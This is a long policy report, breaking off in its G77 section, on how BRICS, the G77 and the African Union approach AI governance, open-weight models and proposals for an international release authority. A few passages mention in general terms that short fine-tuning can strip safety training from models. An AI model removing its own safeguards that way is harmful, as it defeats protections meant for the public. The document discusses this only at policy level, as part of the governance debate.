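# BRICS, the G77 and the African Union on AI governance and access to AI technology

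## The three blocs, open-weight models and the idea of a release authority

Developing countries coordinate their positions in world politics through BRICS, the Group of 77 and the African Union, all of which now regularly discuss artificial intelligence (AI). BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and now has 11 member countries. The Group of 77 and China, or G77, is the main negotiating group of developing countries at the United Nations. The African Union (AU) brings together Africa's 55 states. Most of the countries in these groups use advanced AI but cannot build it, although China builds a great deal of it.

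The others' access to AI depends partly on whether developers publish their models or only sell access to them. Anyone can download and run a published model. As models have grown more capable, researchers, company heads and some governments have proposed international bodies that could limit what developers build or publish. No such body exists. If governments tried to create one, the three groupings would have a strong interest in its rules and might have enough influence to shape or stop it.

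### What publishing a model's weights means

Current AI models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which the network processes huge amounts of text and other data while a program gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips. The result is a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model.

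An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open-source AI" is a looser, disputed term that diplomatic texts rarely define. In strict use, it also covers the code and information about the training, so that outsiders can study how the developer made the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) also distinguishes open weights from access through a company's servers, usually via an application programming interface (API). With this kind of access, customers send requests and receive answers, but the weights stay with the company, which can log or refuse requests or end the service.

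A company's home government can also cut off access to its models. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, and that the company briefly had to withdraw both. Nobody could have withdrawn a model already stored on a ministry's own machines.

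The same property makes publication irreversible. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can fix the model or take it down, but once the weights are public, it cannot see or reach the copies on other people's computers. The safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon, but a short round of further training, called fine-tuning, can undo this. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with all safeguards deliberately removed circulate on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

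Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts all this but still argues against simple restriction, partly because closed models can lose their safeguards too. In a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten hostile examples through OpenAI's own service compromised its safety training for less than 20 cents. Gomes also argues that restriction drives users into unsupervised channels. Much of the evidence for this concerns chips (US prosecutors broke up a ring that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors), and it does not obviously apply to weights, since people can only pass around a file that someone has published or leaked. The fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence, but a company can still close the account of a customer who abuses fine-tuning, while nobody can withdraw open weights that have already been downloaded.

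Gomes is most persuasive on why poorer countries care about open-weight models. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI needs. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. A country without such hardware cannot train a leading model, whatever its laws or strategies, but it can download one that somebody else has trained, pick a version small enough for ordinary servers and adapt it to local languages and needs.

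A body that controlled releases would presumably focus on the most capable models, though, and these tend to be too large for ordinary servers. A government with modest hardware might therefore lose little at first from a ban on publishing them. It would probably lose more over time, because developers often train their small models on the output of large ones.

### Who makes the leading open-weight models

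In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Nearly all of China's leading models have open weights, while the most advanced American models are closed, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*. Singapore's national AI program builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei markets models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, across Africa. Meta in the United States publishes some models but holds back its most advanced, and Mistral in France releases both open and proprietary models.

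These models are close enough to the frontier to matter for safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An international rule on publishing weights would therefore first affect companies in China, a BRICS member, and then everyone who builds on their work.

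### Proposals for a release authority

A release authority would be an international body with the power to decide whether the weights of a highly capable model may be published. Today the developer decides, within the limits set by its government. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. It proposed tiers of openness that a developer would have to qualify for through risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

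Most of the best-known proposals for an international body would apply controls at the training stage, before release. This would restrict the release of weights about as much or more, because developers can't publish a model that nobody was allowed to train.

The most detailed of these plans is a full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or individual calculations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need advance approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. A "Coalition Technical Body" would examine the code and data, could demand copies of the model, and could order a pause if it saw worrying behavior. DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model that made DeepSeek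 famous in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the proposed ceiling. A lower ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, and so to anyone who had downloaded one and wanted to improve it on a large scale.

Developing countries would have little say in this arrangement. An Executive Council would set policy, appoint the technical body's head and be able to veto that body's decisions. Its first members would be the United States and China. It could admit others later, or invite them to take part in debates. States outside the treaty could not obtain AI chips. Even members could not keep a cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages.

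The Existential Risk Observatory, another nonprofit, has proposed a more conditional treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and a co-author set out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Under this Conditional AI Safety Treaty, AI development would pause once AI safety institutes determined that the risks, including loss of human control, had become unacceptable, according to the Observatory's summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Governments might find this easier to sign because it would not restrict them until the pause began. But these specialized testing bodies would decide when to pause, and few developing countries have one.

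OpenAI's version is vaguer, and the company has a large stake in the outcome. In May 2026 it backed a global AI body under US leadership with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The next month, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for an international organization that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed." In a *Financial Times* article of July 1, Altman described a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. As SiliconANGLE observed, it is unclear how the rules would be enforced, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data center.

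Altman's last element makes access a reward for compliance. That offer is valuable to a government that cannot train its own models, but it also creates a form of dependence that open weights would avoid.

Other writers propose something less than a release authority. Gomes wants a multilateral institution for AI with roughly the role that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, has for nuclear energy. It would rely on safeguards in the chips and let the weights circulate freely. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) suggests a working group of American and Chinese experts, which might eventually agree on standards for high-risk open-weight models.

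Governments have adopted none of these plans. The UN's new AI bodies discuss and report, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026, is not a release authority either. The most obvious obstacle is the United States, because every plan described above needs its participation and OpenAI's needs its leadership. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Donald Trump said much the same to the UN General Assembly in September, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that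 Kratsios warned the Security Council the next day against a drift "toward global governance."

Pressure for oversight has nevertheless grown. On November 23, 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed regional pools of GPUs for countries that lack them. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Guterres did not address who may publish weights in his call. Still, Barbados, a G77 country, hosted a discussion of both safety and access and treated them as compatible.

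### How the three blocs decide, and whom they bind

BRICS has no founding treaty. According to Outlook Business' *BRICS Summit 2026*, South Africa joined the original four members in 2011, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2024, and Indonesia joined in 2025. Saudi Arabia's membership is doubtful. It has not accepted full membership and sends lower-level delegations, according to Polity's *India hosts BRICS summit as Iran war tests bloc unity* (2026), but DW notes that official BRICS materials generally list it as a member. The count of 11 members includes Saudi Arabia.

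The BRICS chair rotates each year, and India held it in 2026. The chair runs the meetings and steers the drafting but cannot commit the other members. Decisions need consensus, so any member can hold up a text. Polity reports that before the New Delhi summit of September 2026, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates were hindering a joint declaration. Even an agreed declaration creates no legal duty. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, describes the bloc as informal and nonbinding. According to Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026), the bloc's recent accomplishments lie in its power to bring leaders together, and its difficulty in speaking with one voice is a risk to its future.

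The G77 is older and much larger. Seventy-seven developing countries founded it in 1964, and by its own count it now has 134 members, more than two-thirds as many as the UN. Its chair rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, and Uruguay holds the post in New York for 2026. Its highest decision-making body is the South Summit, a meeting of leaders that has taken place only three times, most recently in Kampala in 2024. Day to day, diplomats in New York negotiate a common position by consensus, and the chair's delegation presents it.

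The group's declarations are not binding. It gets results by sponsoring and negotiating UN resolutions, though most General Assembly resolutions are also only recommendations to governments. Its size gives it influence but also makes it slow and rigid. Novoselova and Baumann (2026) argue in a German journal on the UN that the group's internal processes hamper the dialogue among states that it should make easier.

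Unlike BRICS and the G77, the AU has a founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, and permanent institutions. Its highest organ is the Assembly of heads of state and government, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. One of these leaders chairs the Assembly for a year. The Commission in Addis Ababa runs daily business, and its chairperson also speaks for the Union. In principle, the AU can bind its members. The Assembly can issue regulations and directives, the Act provides for sanctions against states that ignore AU decisions, and AU conventions bind the states that ratify them. Declarations, recommendations and strategies are not binding.

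The memberships overlap heavily, as the position of the BRICS countries makes clear.

| Country | BRICS | G77 | AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Ethiopia, South Africa | Member | Member | Member |
| Brazil, India, Indonesia, Iran, United Arab Emirates | Member | Member | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Listed, but has not accepted full membership | Member | No |
| China | Member | Listed by the group, but does not consider itself a member | No |
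| Russia | Member | No | No |

The G77 lists China as a member, but China supports the group's policies without considering itself a member, according to TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in Abu Dhabi. The group's chair therefore delivers statements on behalf of "the Group of 77 and China." This arrangement lets China stand with developing countries at the UN while negotiating separately with the United States as the other AI power. Russia has no comparable tie to the G77.

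Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa could in theory carry a common position on AI from one bloc to the next, but tension between Egypt and Ethiopia could make it difficult to agree on one. BRICS Info (2026), summarizing an article in *Foreign Policy*, lists that tension among the frictions that already obstruct consensus in BRICS.

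## BRICS: the Rio statement of 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration of 2026

Despite those frictions, BRICS leaders adopted a long statement on AI, the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, at their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro under Brazil's chairmanship. It is still the bloc's fullest joint account of what it wants from AI and AI governance. The leaders encouraged open-source development but reserved each government's right to decide how much of it to allow. Before the next summit, the BRICS foreign ministers met and failed to issue a joint text, for reasons that had no visible connection with AI. In September 2026, the leaders met in New Delhi and adopted a general declaration that covered AI among dozens of other subjects.

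### Guidelines for civilian AI

The leaders accurately called the Rio text "a set of guidelines." D'Auria reported on the Brazilian chair's website that the member countries' heads of state signed it. The text does not commit them to deadlines, reporting duties or a procedure for checking on one another. Governments are supposed to apply the guidelines through their own laws or international frameworks that already apply to them, and to develop compatible technical standards in "inclusive, transparent, and consensus-based processes."

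The guidelines cover only the non-military use of AI. This limit would soon cause problems for a release authority, because the same weights can help a hospital read scans and an army pick targets. The leaders gave no test for telling a civilian model from a military one, so a government that wanted to keep a model outside an international body's authority could call it military without contradicting anything it had agreed to in Rio.

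The leaders were much firmer about who should govern AI. They put the United Nations at the center and wrote that countries must avoid fragmented and duplicated governance efforts "at all costs." They argued that a growing number of separate initiatives may deepen existing inequalities between countries and make the resulting rules less legitimate. A small foreign ministry has practical reasons to agree, since it cannot staff a dozen parallel negotiations and may not have a seat in all of them.

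The Rio statement does, however, recognize the "complementary roles" of regional and multi-stakeholder frameworks. A year later, China led the founding of WAICO, a separate organization with its own members. This is hard to reconcile with the statement's insistence on avoiding duplication unless WAICO counts as complementary.

It is less clear what the UN would do at the center. The leaders wanted developing countries to have a meaningful part in decisions under UN initiatives and to receive capacity building, meaning help with skills, institutions, computing power and money. They did not ask the UN to license or inspect models. They also wrote that global governance must operate "under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter" and respect sovereignty. Taken literally, this rules out an international body that could overrule a national regulator, though a government could still accept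 such a body by treaty and write its decisions into national law. The wording would be most useful to a country that had not joined a release authority and wanted to reject its claims.

### Sovereignty, access, intellectual property and standards

Under the heading of digital sovereignty, the BRICS leaders supported every country's right to regulate AI within its jurisdiction, develop its own research and talent, pursue "technological autonomy," and protect its citizens from AI risks. This presents safety as something each state provides for its own people, whereas supporters of a release authority start from the idea that a dangerous model published in one country endangers all the others.

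A few lines later the leaders warned against "regulatory fragmentation," although letting every country write its own rules is likely to cause it. The closest thing to a solution in the text is compatible technical standards. These might work for data formats or testing methods, but they would not settle a disagreement where one government allows a model to be published and another considers it dangerous.

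The passage on access is probably the most important for poorer countries. The leaders declared that all countries, whatever their stage of development, have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI." Including "develop" makes this a large claim. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict that right almost everywhere, by capping the computing power used in training and denying AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Altman's proposed forum would make the technology available to countries that follow its rules, which could satisfy the rights to benefit from and use AI but do little for the right to develop it.

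To make the right practical, the leaders called for cooperation on access to AI technology and "critical components," fewer barriers to research finance, and help with skills and risk management, especially in low- and middle-income countries. They did not specify the components, though advanced chips are the most likely candidate, and did not mention export controls or the United States. They also asked for developing countries to have fair and secure access to good data, within the limits of privacy, intellectual property and national security law.

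The statement's paragraph on intellectual property is the hardest to reconcile with open models. The leaders wanted a balance between owners' rights and the public interest, including the international transfer of technology. But they also wanted copyrighted work protected against unauthorized use by AI, with fair payment for its owners and transparency about models' inputs and outputs. A developer that gives its model away has less revenue from which to pay authors than one that sells access. Publishing a model's weights would also not be enough to make its inputs transparent, because weights do not come with a list of the texts and images used in training. Countries that mainly want to download good models and countries that mainly want payment for their writers and musicians could both cite the statement's paragraph in support.

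The leaders wanted public authorities, standards organizations and specialized UN agencies to take part in setting technical standards, and they warned against letting the process become a barrier to market entry for smaller companies and developing economies. The same warning could be used to object to an expensive release test. If a developer had to pay for months of specialist evaluation before publishing a model, large companies could absorb the cost more easily than a university in Ethiopia or a start-up in Indonesia. An authority could meet the objection by exempting small models or paying for the tests itself.

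Much of the remaining text concerns the effects of AI on work, education, the environment and culture. To deal with biased systems, the leaders also asked for "independent audit mechanisms" and standards for assessing risk. They evidently have no objection in principle to outsiders examining a model, but they did not suggest that an auditor should be able to stop its publication.

### The openness paragraph

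The paragraph on openness has a bold title, "AI Should be Open and Promote Innovation Ecosystems," but its three sentences commit no one to much.

In the first, the BRICS leaders "encourage open-source development" along with international scientific and technological cooperation. They did not define open source, so the phrase could mean a model's weights, its code, or just the software tools around it. They encouraged it because openness helps countries build their own capacity to research, adapt and deploy AI, and because it lets researchers, developers and organizations "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" AI systems. The second reason suggests the strict meaning of open source, since a full audit needs more than the weights.

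The same sentence contains the qualifier "in line with national policies and priorities," which lets each government decide how much openness it has promised. A country with no policy on open source has nothing to change. A country that publishes its best models this year could stop next year and still comply, because its priorities would have changed. Even a national ban on releasing the weights of highly capable models would comply, since a ban is also a national policy. The leaders used a similar qualifier later, when they supported open-source applications in areas such as health, education and agriculture "in accordance with national laws and priorities."

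The second sentence comes closest to an objection to restrictions. The leaders wanted meaningful participation and collaborative approaches "to avoid barriers to global AI development and supply chains." A negotiator could quote this line against an international ban on publishing certain weights, since the ban would surely be a barrier for anyone who had planned to build on them. But the reference to supply chains suggests the drafters were thinking at least partly of chips and other hardware. Supporters of a release authority could also reply that a body in which all countries had a voice would be the sort of collaborative approach the leaders asked for.

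In the third sentence they encouraged the development of "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models." Foundational models, more often called foundation models, are general models that others adapt to particular tasks. The sentence does not mention national policies, so on its face it is the statement's least guarded support for open models. However, it describes efficient, specialized models, which are more or less the opposite of the huge general-purpose systems that a release authority would probably control. A government could support every model of this kind and still vote to keep the most capable weights private. In practice the two groups are harder to separate, since developers often use large models to train small ones.

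The statement does not use the word "weights" or take a position on whether anyone may restrict a model's release. The drafters are unlikely to have overlooked the subject, because DeepSeek had drawn wide attention to open-weight models six months earlier and China took part in the negotiations. A more plausible explanation is that 11 governments with different interests could agree only on general language, although the text alone does not prove this.

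The Rio statement is weak evidence that BRICS would defend open weights for their own sake. It is better evidence that BRICS members want to keep their policy space, the freedom to make their own rules without outside constraint. They could use that freedom to publish models or to withhold them. An outside authority that made the choice for them would conflict with the statement, whichever option it imposed.

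### Misuse and artificial general intelligence

The paragraph on safety is in tension with the one on openness. In it, the BRICS leaders wrote that countries must promote innovation and access while dealing with "both immediate and long-term risks," and stressed the need for collective protection against malicious uses. They wanted developers to design AI systems to allow "effective detection and prevention of misuse," and gave fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation as examples.

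Open-weight models do badly by this standard because their developers cannot see how people use them and users can remove the safeguards. Developers can still prevent some misuse, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Banks and police can also catch a fraud without knowing which model the fraudster used. But a requirement that the system itself enable detection would be very hard to meet once the weights are public.

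The leaders did not say whether openness or the prevention of misuse should take priority when the two conflict. They also qualified the safety paragraph, asking countries to address risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations." In practice, each government still strikes its own balance, and both sides in a negotiation over a release authority could accurately quote the Rio statement to support their positions.

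Near the end, the leaders called for "a prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. They wanted ethical research and responsible deployment, and hoped that AGI would speed up economic growth in developing countries. The danger they described was economic, that AGI "in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence.

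This fear differs from the one behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which aims to prevent the creation of AI that humans cannot control. In another paragraph, the BRICS leaders wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight," but they did not connect this with AGI or suggest that anyone should stop building more capable systems. They might therefore object to an authority that let a handful of licensed companies keep the strongest models while forbidding everyone else to publish comparable ones, because it would produce the concentration they warned against. A ban on training such models anywhere would be less open to that complaint, though developing countries could still object to a treaty run by the United States and China.

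In a joint statement, the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) observed that AI capability remains concentrated in a few countries and firms, which deepens the digital divide. The academies do not speak for governments, but their statement suggests that scientists in the BRICS countries share this concern with the diplomats who drafted the Rio text.

### The promise of a common position

In the last paragraph, the BRICS leaders promised only to "seek to adopt a common, proactive position" in support of a fairer digital environment. They would also help get two UN bodies working, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and coordinate their efforts to promote the guidelines in other international forums. The leaders set up no working group for this and chose no country to speak for the rest, so delegations would have to organize any coordination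 themselves for each meeting.

The leaders also invited other developing countries to contribute to the guidelines and said they were willing to revisit them. The most natural contributors would be the partner countries, which take part in BRICS work without full membership. In their main Rio declaration, the leaders of BRICS (2025) listed ten of them: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. They also underlined the significance of the AI statement there, but the statement itself was issued only in the name of "the BRICS Leaders" and does not name any partners. D'Auria likewise mentioned only member countries as signatories. Partner status therefore does not show that a government, such as Nigeria's or Vietnam's, has endorsed the AI guidelines.

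### The foreign ministers' meeting of May 2026

India began preparing to chair BRICS while Brazil was still chair. On September 26, 2025, India chaired a meeting of BRICS foreign ministers in New York, which produced a joint media statement (BRICS, 2025). In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, whose declaration came from a much wider group of countries and international organizations than BRICS (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

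The next important BRICS text came from the foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi on May 14 and 15, 2026. India had to publish a "Chair's Statement and Outcome Document" instead of a joint statement. A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting. It can record broad agreement without every delegation accepting every word, so chairs tend to issue one when negotiations over a joint text have failed.

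The cause was disagreement over the Middle East. *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026), which reproduces the document, quotes an Al Jazeera report that blamed internal divisions over the Iran war. Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) gives the same explanation. Paragraph 21 of India's text records "differing views among some members" on the region and lists points that individual countries had raised, including sovereignty, shipping and the protection of civilians. India also added footnotes to two other passages, one on Gaza and the Palestinian Authority and one on the Red Sea and Yemen, each recording that one unnamed member had reservations.

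There is no such footnote on AI. In paragraph 49, the ministers "recognized" AI's potential for growth and sustainable development and called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible while keeping the technology safe, secure, inclusive and reliable. They also mentioned energy efficiency, trustworthy AI and reducing risks. They congratulated India on its summit and acknowledged the World AI Conference in Shanghai, giving the two largest members some credit each. Since India marked disagreement elsewhere in the document, the lack of a footnote on AI is fairly good evidence that AI played no part in the failure.

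In paragraph 49, the ministers did not mention open source or repeat that the UN should be at the center of AI governance. But they "committed to implement" the Rio statement, which covers both. NDTV (2026) reported this as a commitment by BRICS members, which is slightly awkward because the members did not jointly issue the document. Some outlets missed the distinction. TV BRICS's *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs adopt joint statement* (2026) described the 63 paragraphs as a coordinated position, and The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) presented the AI and digital passages as a strategy. The confusion does little harm on AI, since there is no recorded dissent on it. Still, the members' position on AI can lose formal standing because of a dispute about something else.

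Paragraph 49 also required little of the members, none of whom had to publish a model, share chips or accept an inspection. Eleven governments can agree on such a paragraph while disagreeing about almost everything a binding rule would entail. The members had something to lose over the war in the Middle East, so their failure to agree on it is a better guide to how BRICS would negotiate over model releases than their agreement on paragraph 49 in May.

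### The New Delhi Declaration

Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reports that the leaders adopted the declaration on September 12, 2026. Their foreign ministers had failed to agree on a joint text four months earlier. The war still divided the members, but the leaders found wording on the Middle East that governments on opposite sides could sign. According to 人民网's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the declaration on the *People's Daily* website, they expressed deep concern about the escalation, urged all parties to show the greatest possible restraint and encouraged dialogue.

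On AI, the leaders mostly kept to the language of the foreign ministers' May document. According to Xinhua's English report, they recognized AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. According to 人民网's summary, they linked the use of AI for growth and social good to a fair and prosperous future for all countries, especially those of the Global South, and acknowledged the Shanghai conference's contribution to international cooperation. BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.*, a digest of a *Japan Times* article, adds that they called for cooperation on AI's accessibility, safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability. All of these points appear in paragraph 49 of the May document, several in nearly the same words.

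The drafters reused other parts of the May document too. El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) has a long paragraph on reforming global governance that closely matches the ministers' version, including its reference to the "central role of the UN in the international system." Because this phrase applies to world politics generally, it is less useful in an argument about which organization should control AI models than the Rio sentence, which made the UN central to AI governance in particular.

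| Subject | Rio AI statement, July 2025 | Chair's statement, May 2026 | New Delhi Declaration, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Encouragement, in line with national policies and priorities | No direct mention, but a commitment to implement the Rio statement | No explicit endorsement of China's open-source proposal |
| Access | A right of all countries to benefit from, develop and use AI | Cooperation to make AI resources more accessible | Cooperation on accessibility |
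| Role of the UN | Central to AI governance | Central to the international system | Central to the international system |
| Safety | Protection against misuse, and attention to immediate and long-term risks | Safety, security and reliability, and the reduction of risks | Safety, security and reliability |
| AGI | Prudence, and a warning about concentration | No mention | No mention in the Chinese summary |

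The most noticeable change is from a right to "develop" AI to cooperation on making it accessible. Accessibility is a much smaller request, which a company could satisfy by selling cheap subscriptions to a closed model. But the change does not show that BRICS had abandoned the larger claim. The Rio text was a special statement on AI, while the New Delhi Declaration also had to cover wars, trade, climate, health, development banks and other subjects, which is enough to explain its shorter AI passage. The foreign ministers had also committed themselves to the Rio statement only four months earlier.

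Two passages outside the AI paragraph also bear on access. The leaders welcomed the opening of a BRICS center for industrial skills, run with the UN Industrial Development Organization, which arranges exchanges on using AI in industry. They also condemned unilateral coercive measures, especially sanctions, that break international law. In the complete Chinese version, 新京报's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), they also said that such measures widen the digital divide, and opposed sanctions that the UN Security Council has not authorized. The leaders did not name chip export controls, and it is debatable whether those controls break international law. But a treaty that denied chips to non-members without the Security Council's approval would invite the same complaint.

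### China's open-source proposal

The day after the leaders adopted the declaration, Xi Jinping made a much more specific offer. He said China would take the lead in building a BRICS open-source AI zone, support joint work on large language models, run training courses and create an open AI ecosystem, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网, *习近平就推进“大金砖合作”提出人工智能开源普惠等五项倡议*, 2026).

It is unclear what the zone would be. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) translated the term literally, while Raj's *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (2026) called it a community. The Chinese word, *zhuanqu*, can mean a special area or a dedicated section of a website. The plan could therefore become a substantial program with shared computing power, or little more than a page where BRICS developers download Chinese models.

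The declaration did not explicitly endorse the offer, as the digest of the *Japan Times* article notes. Timing may partly explain this. The leaders adopted their text on Saturday, and Xi did not present the zone until Sunday, at a session that included guests from outside the bloc, according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026).

But diplomats usually settle such texts in advance, and some of Xi's other Sunday proposals had a counterpart in the declaration. Raj lists five proposals, covering open-source AI, special economic zones, a digital cloud platform, smart factories and an alliance of engineers. In the summary published by 人民网, the leaders expressed interest in cooperation between special economic zones, took note of a Chinese proposal for a digital network, and praised a working group on smart manufacturing. The summary contains nothing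 comparable on open-source AI. A summary can leave things out, but this one was for a Chinese audience and gave plenty of space to Chinese initiatives, so its editors would have had good reason to include an endorsement.

This could mean that other members did not want to commit to an AI program led by China. It could also mean that Beijing preferred to keep its most attractive announcement for Xi's speech and never asked for it to be in the declaration. There is no public evidence of a dispute over it, and the two explanations fit the facts about equally well.

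Among BRICS members, India's reluctance about Xi's open-source AI offer would be easiest to understand. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) contrasts the offer with India's attempt to find a path between Washington and Beijing. A September 15 editorial in *The Hindu*, summarized in BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *AI Cooperation*, also placed India on a middle path, saying it avoided joining protests against American-led models and wanted to keep AI development away from national rivalries. Yet the editorial favored joint BRICS work on open-source AI because it could reduce dependence on unpredictable American policy.

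China's commitment to openness is also less settled than the speech suggested. In New Delhi, China presented open-source AI as an alternative to closed American models and criticized countries that use blacklists and technology curbs. But Xi also stressed the balance between development and security, and official Chinese commentary indicated that China should restrict access to the most powerful features of its models, according to the *Japan Times* digest. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) likewise reported that Beijing was considering limits on Chinese models while promoting them abroad.

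China could adopt such limits without breaking any commitment it made in Rio, because the leaders encouraged open-source development only in line with national policies. If it did, the other members would lose access to some of the strongest models available to them, and the joint statement would give them little basis to object.

China takes over the BRICS chair in 2027, and observers expect it to return to AI governance when it hosts the summit. Because China will steer the drafting from the start, the timing of a speech will no longer explain a missing endorsement. If the leaders' text still omits the open-source zone that year, it will be much more likely that other members opposed it or that Beijing reconsidered.

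## The G77 at the United Nations: its statements on AI and what it won

All the BRICS countries except Russia also work with the G77 at the United Nations, so the coordination that the BRICS leaders promised in Rio would have to fit around positions that the larger group negotiates in New York. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the G77 set out its views on AI in a ministerial declaration and at least eight statements. Iraq, the group's chair in 2025, and Uruguay, its successor in 2026, delivered the statements. They all have the same title, *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, so readers can distinguish them only by date.

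The main requests barely changed over those ten months. The group wanted capacity building, financing, technology transfer, computing power and a UN process led by governments. It said much less about open models, and was clearest about them at the start.

### Freely usable models as public goods

The G77's foreign ministers met in New York on September 24, 2025, and adopted a text of more than 260 paragraphs on subjects ranging from sovereign debt to sandstorms. The G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025) counts AI models that people can freely use and adapt as "digital public goods," alongside open-source software (paragraph 67). The ministers argued that such goods help societies direct digital technology to their own development needs, and that these goods urgently need protection from unfair practices and monopolies.

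This comes close to describing an open-weight model. In the Rio statement, the BRICS leaders encouraged open source only in line with national policies, but the G77 ministers attached no such condition to paragraph 67. If freely usable models are public goods, opponents of an authority that stopped their publication could argue that it was withholding a public good.

The ministers were probably thinking of companies, though, rather than a regulator, since it is companies that engage in unfair practices and form monopolies. The ministers also did not distinguish between a small translation model and one that could help an attacker break into a power grid, so they took no position on whether a model's capabilities should affect its release.

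The ministers asked developed countries in particular for more investment and long-term funding for AI capacity building, and wanted technology transfer on "concessional and preferential terms." They also wanted developing countries to share in the financial benefits of data, and worried that AI and other new technologies could reduce governments' freedom to set their own policies. In a separate list of economic demands, they called for an immediate end to unilateral sanctions against developing countries and to "laws and regulations with extraterritorial impact." American export controls on AI chips seem to fit that description because they apply to some chips made outside the United States, but the ministers did not name them.

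The UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance the next day. In the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) for the launch, Iraq asked for affordable financing, technology transfer, fair access to data, and scientific advice that would help developing countries achieve "technological autonomy." Iraq did not repeat the ministers' point about freely usable models.

### Technology transfer and sanctions, January to April 2026

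In its statement of January 13, 2026, as governments began to plan the first full meeting of the Dialogue, the G77 spoke of enabling developing countries to "establish and scale their own AI capabilities," which goes beyond access to other countries' products. It said financing, capacity building and technology transfer should go "in particular from developed to developing countries."

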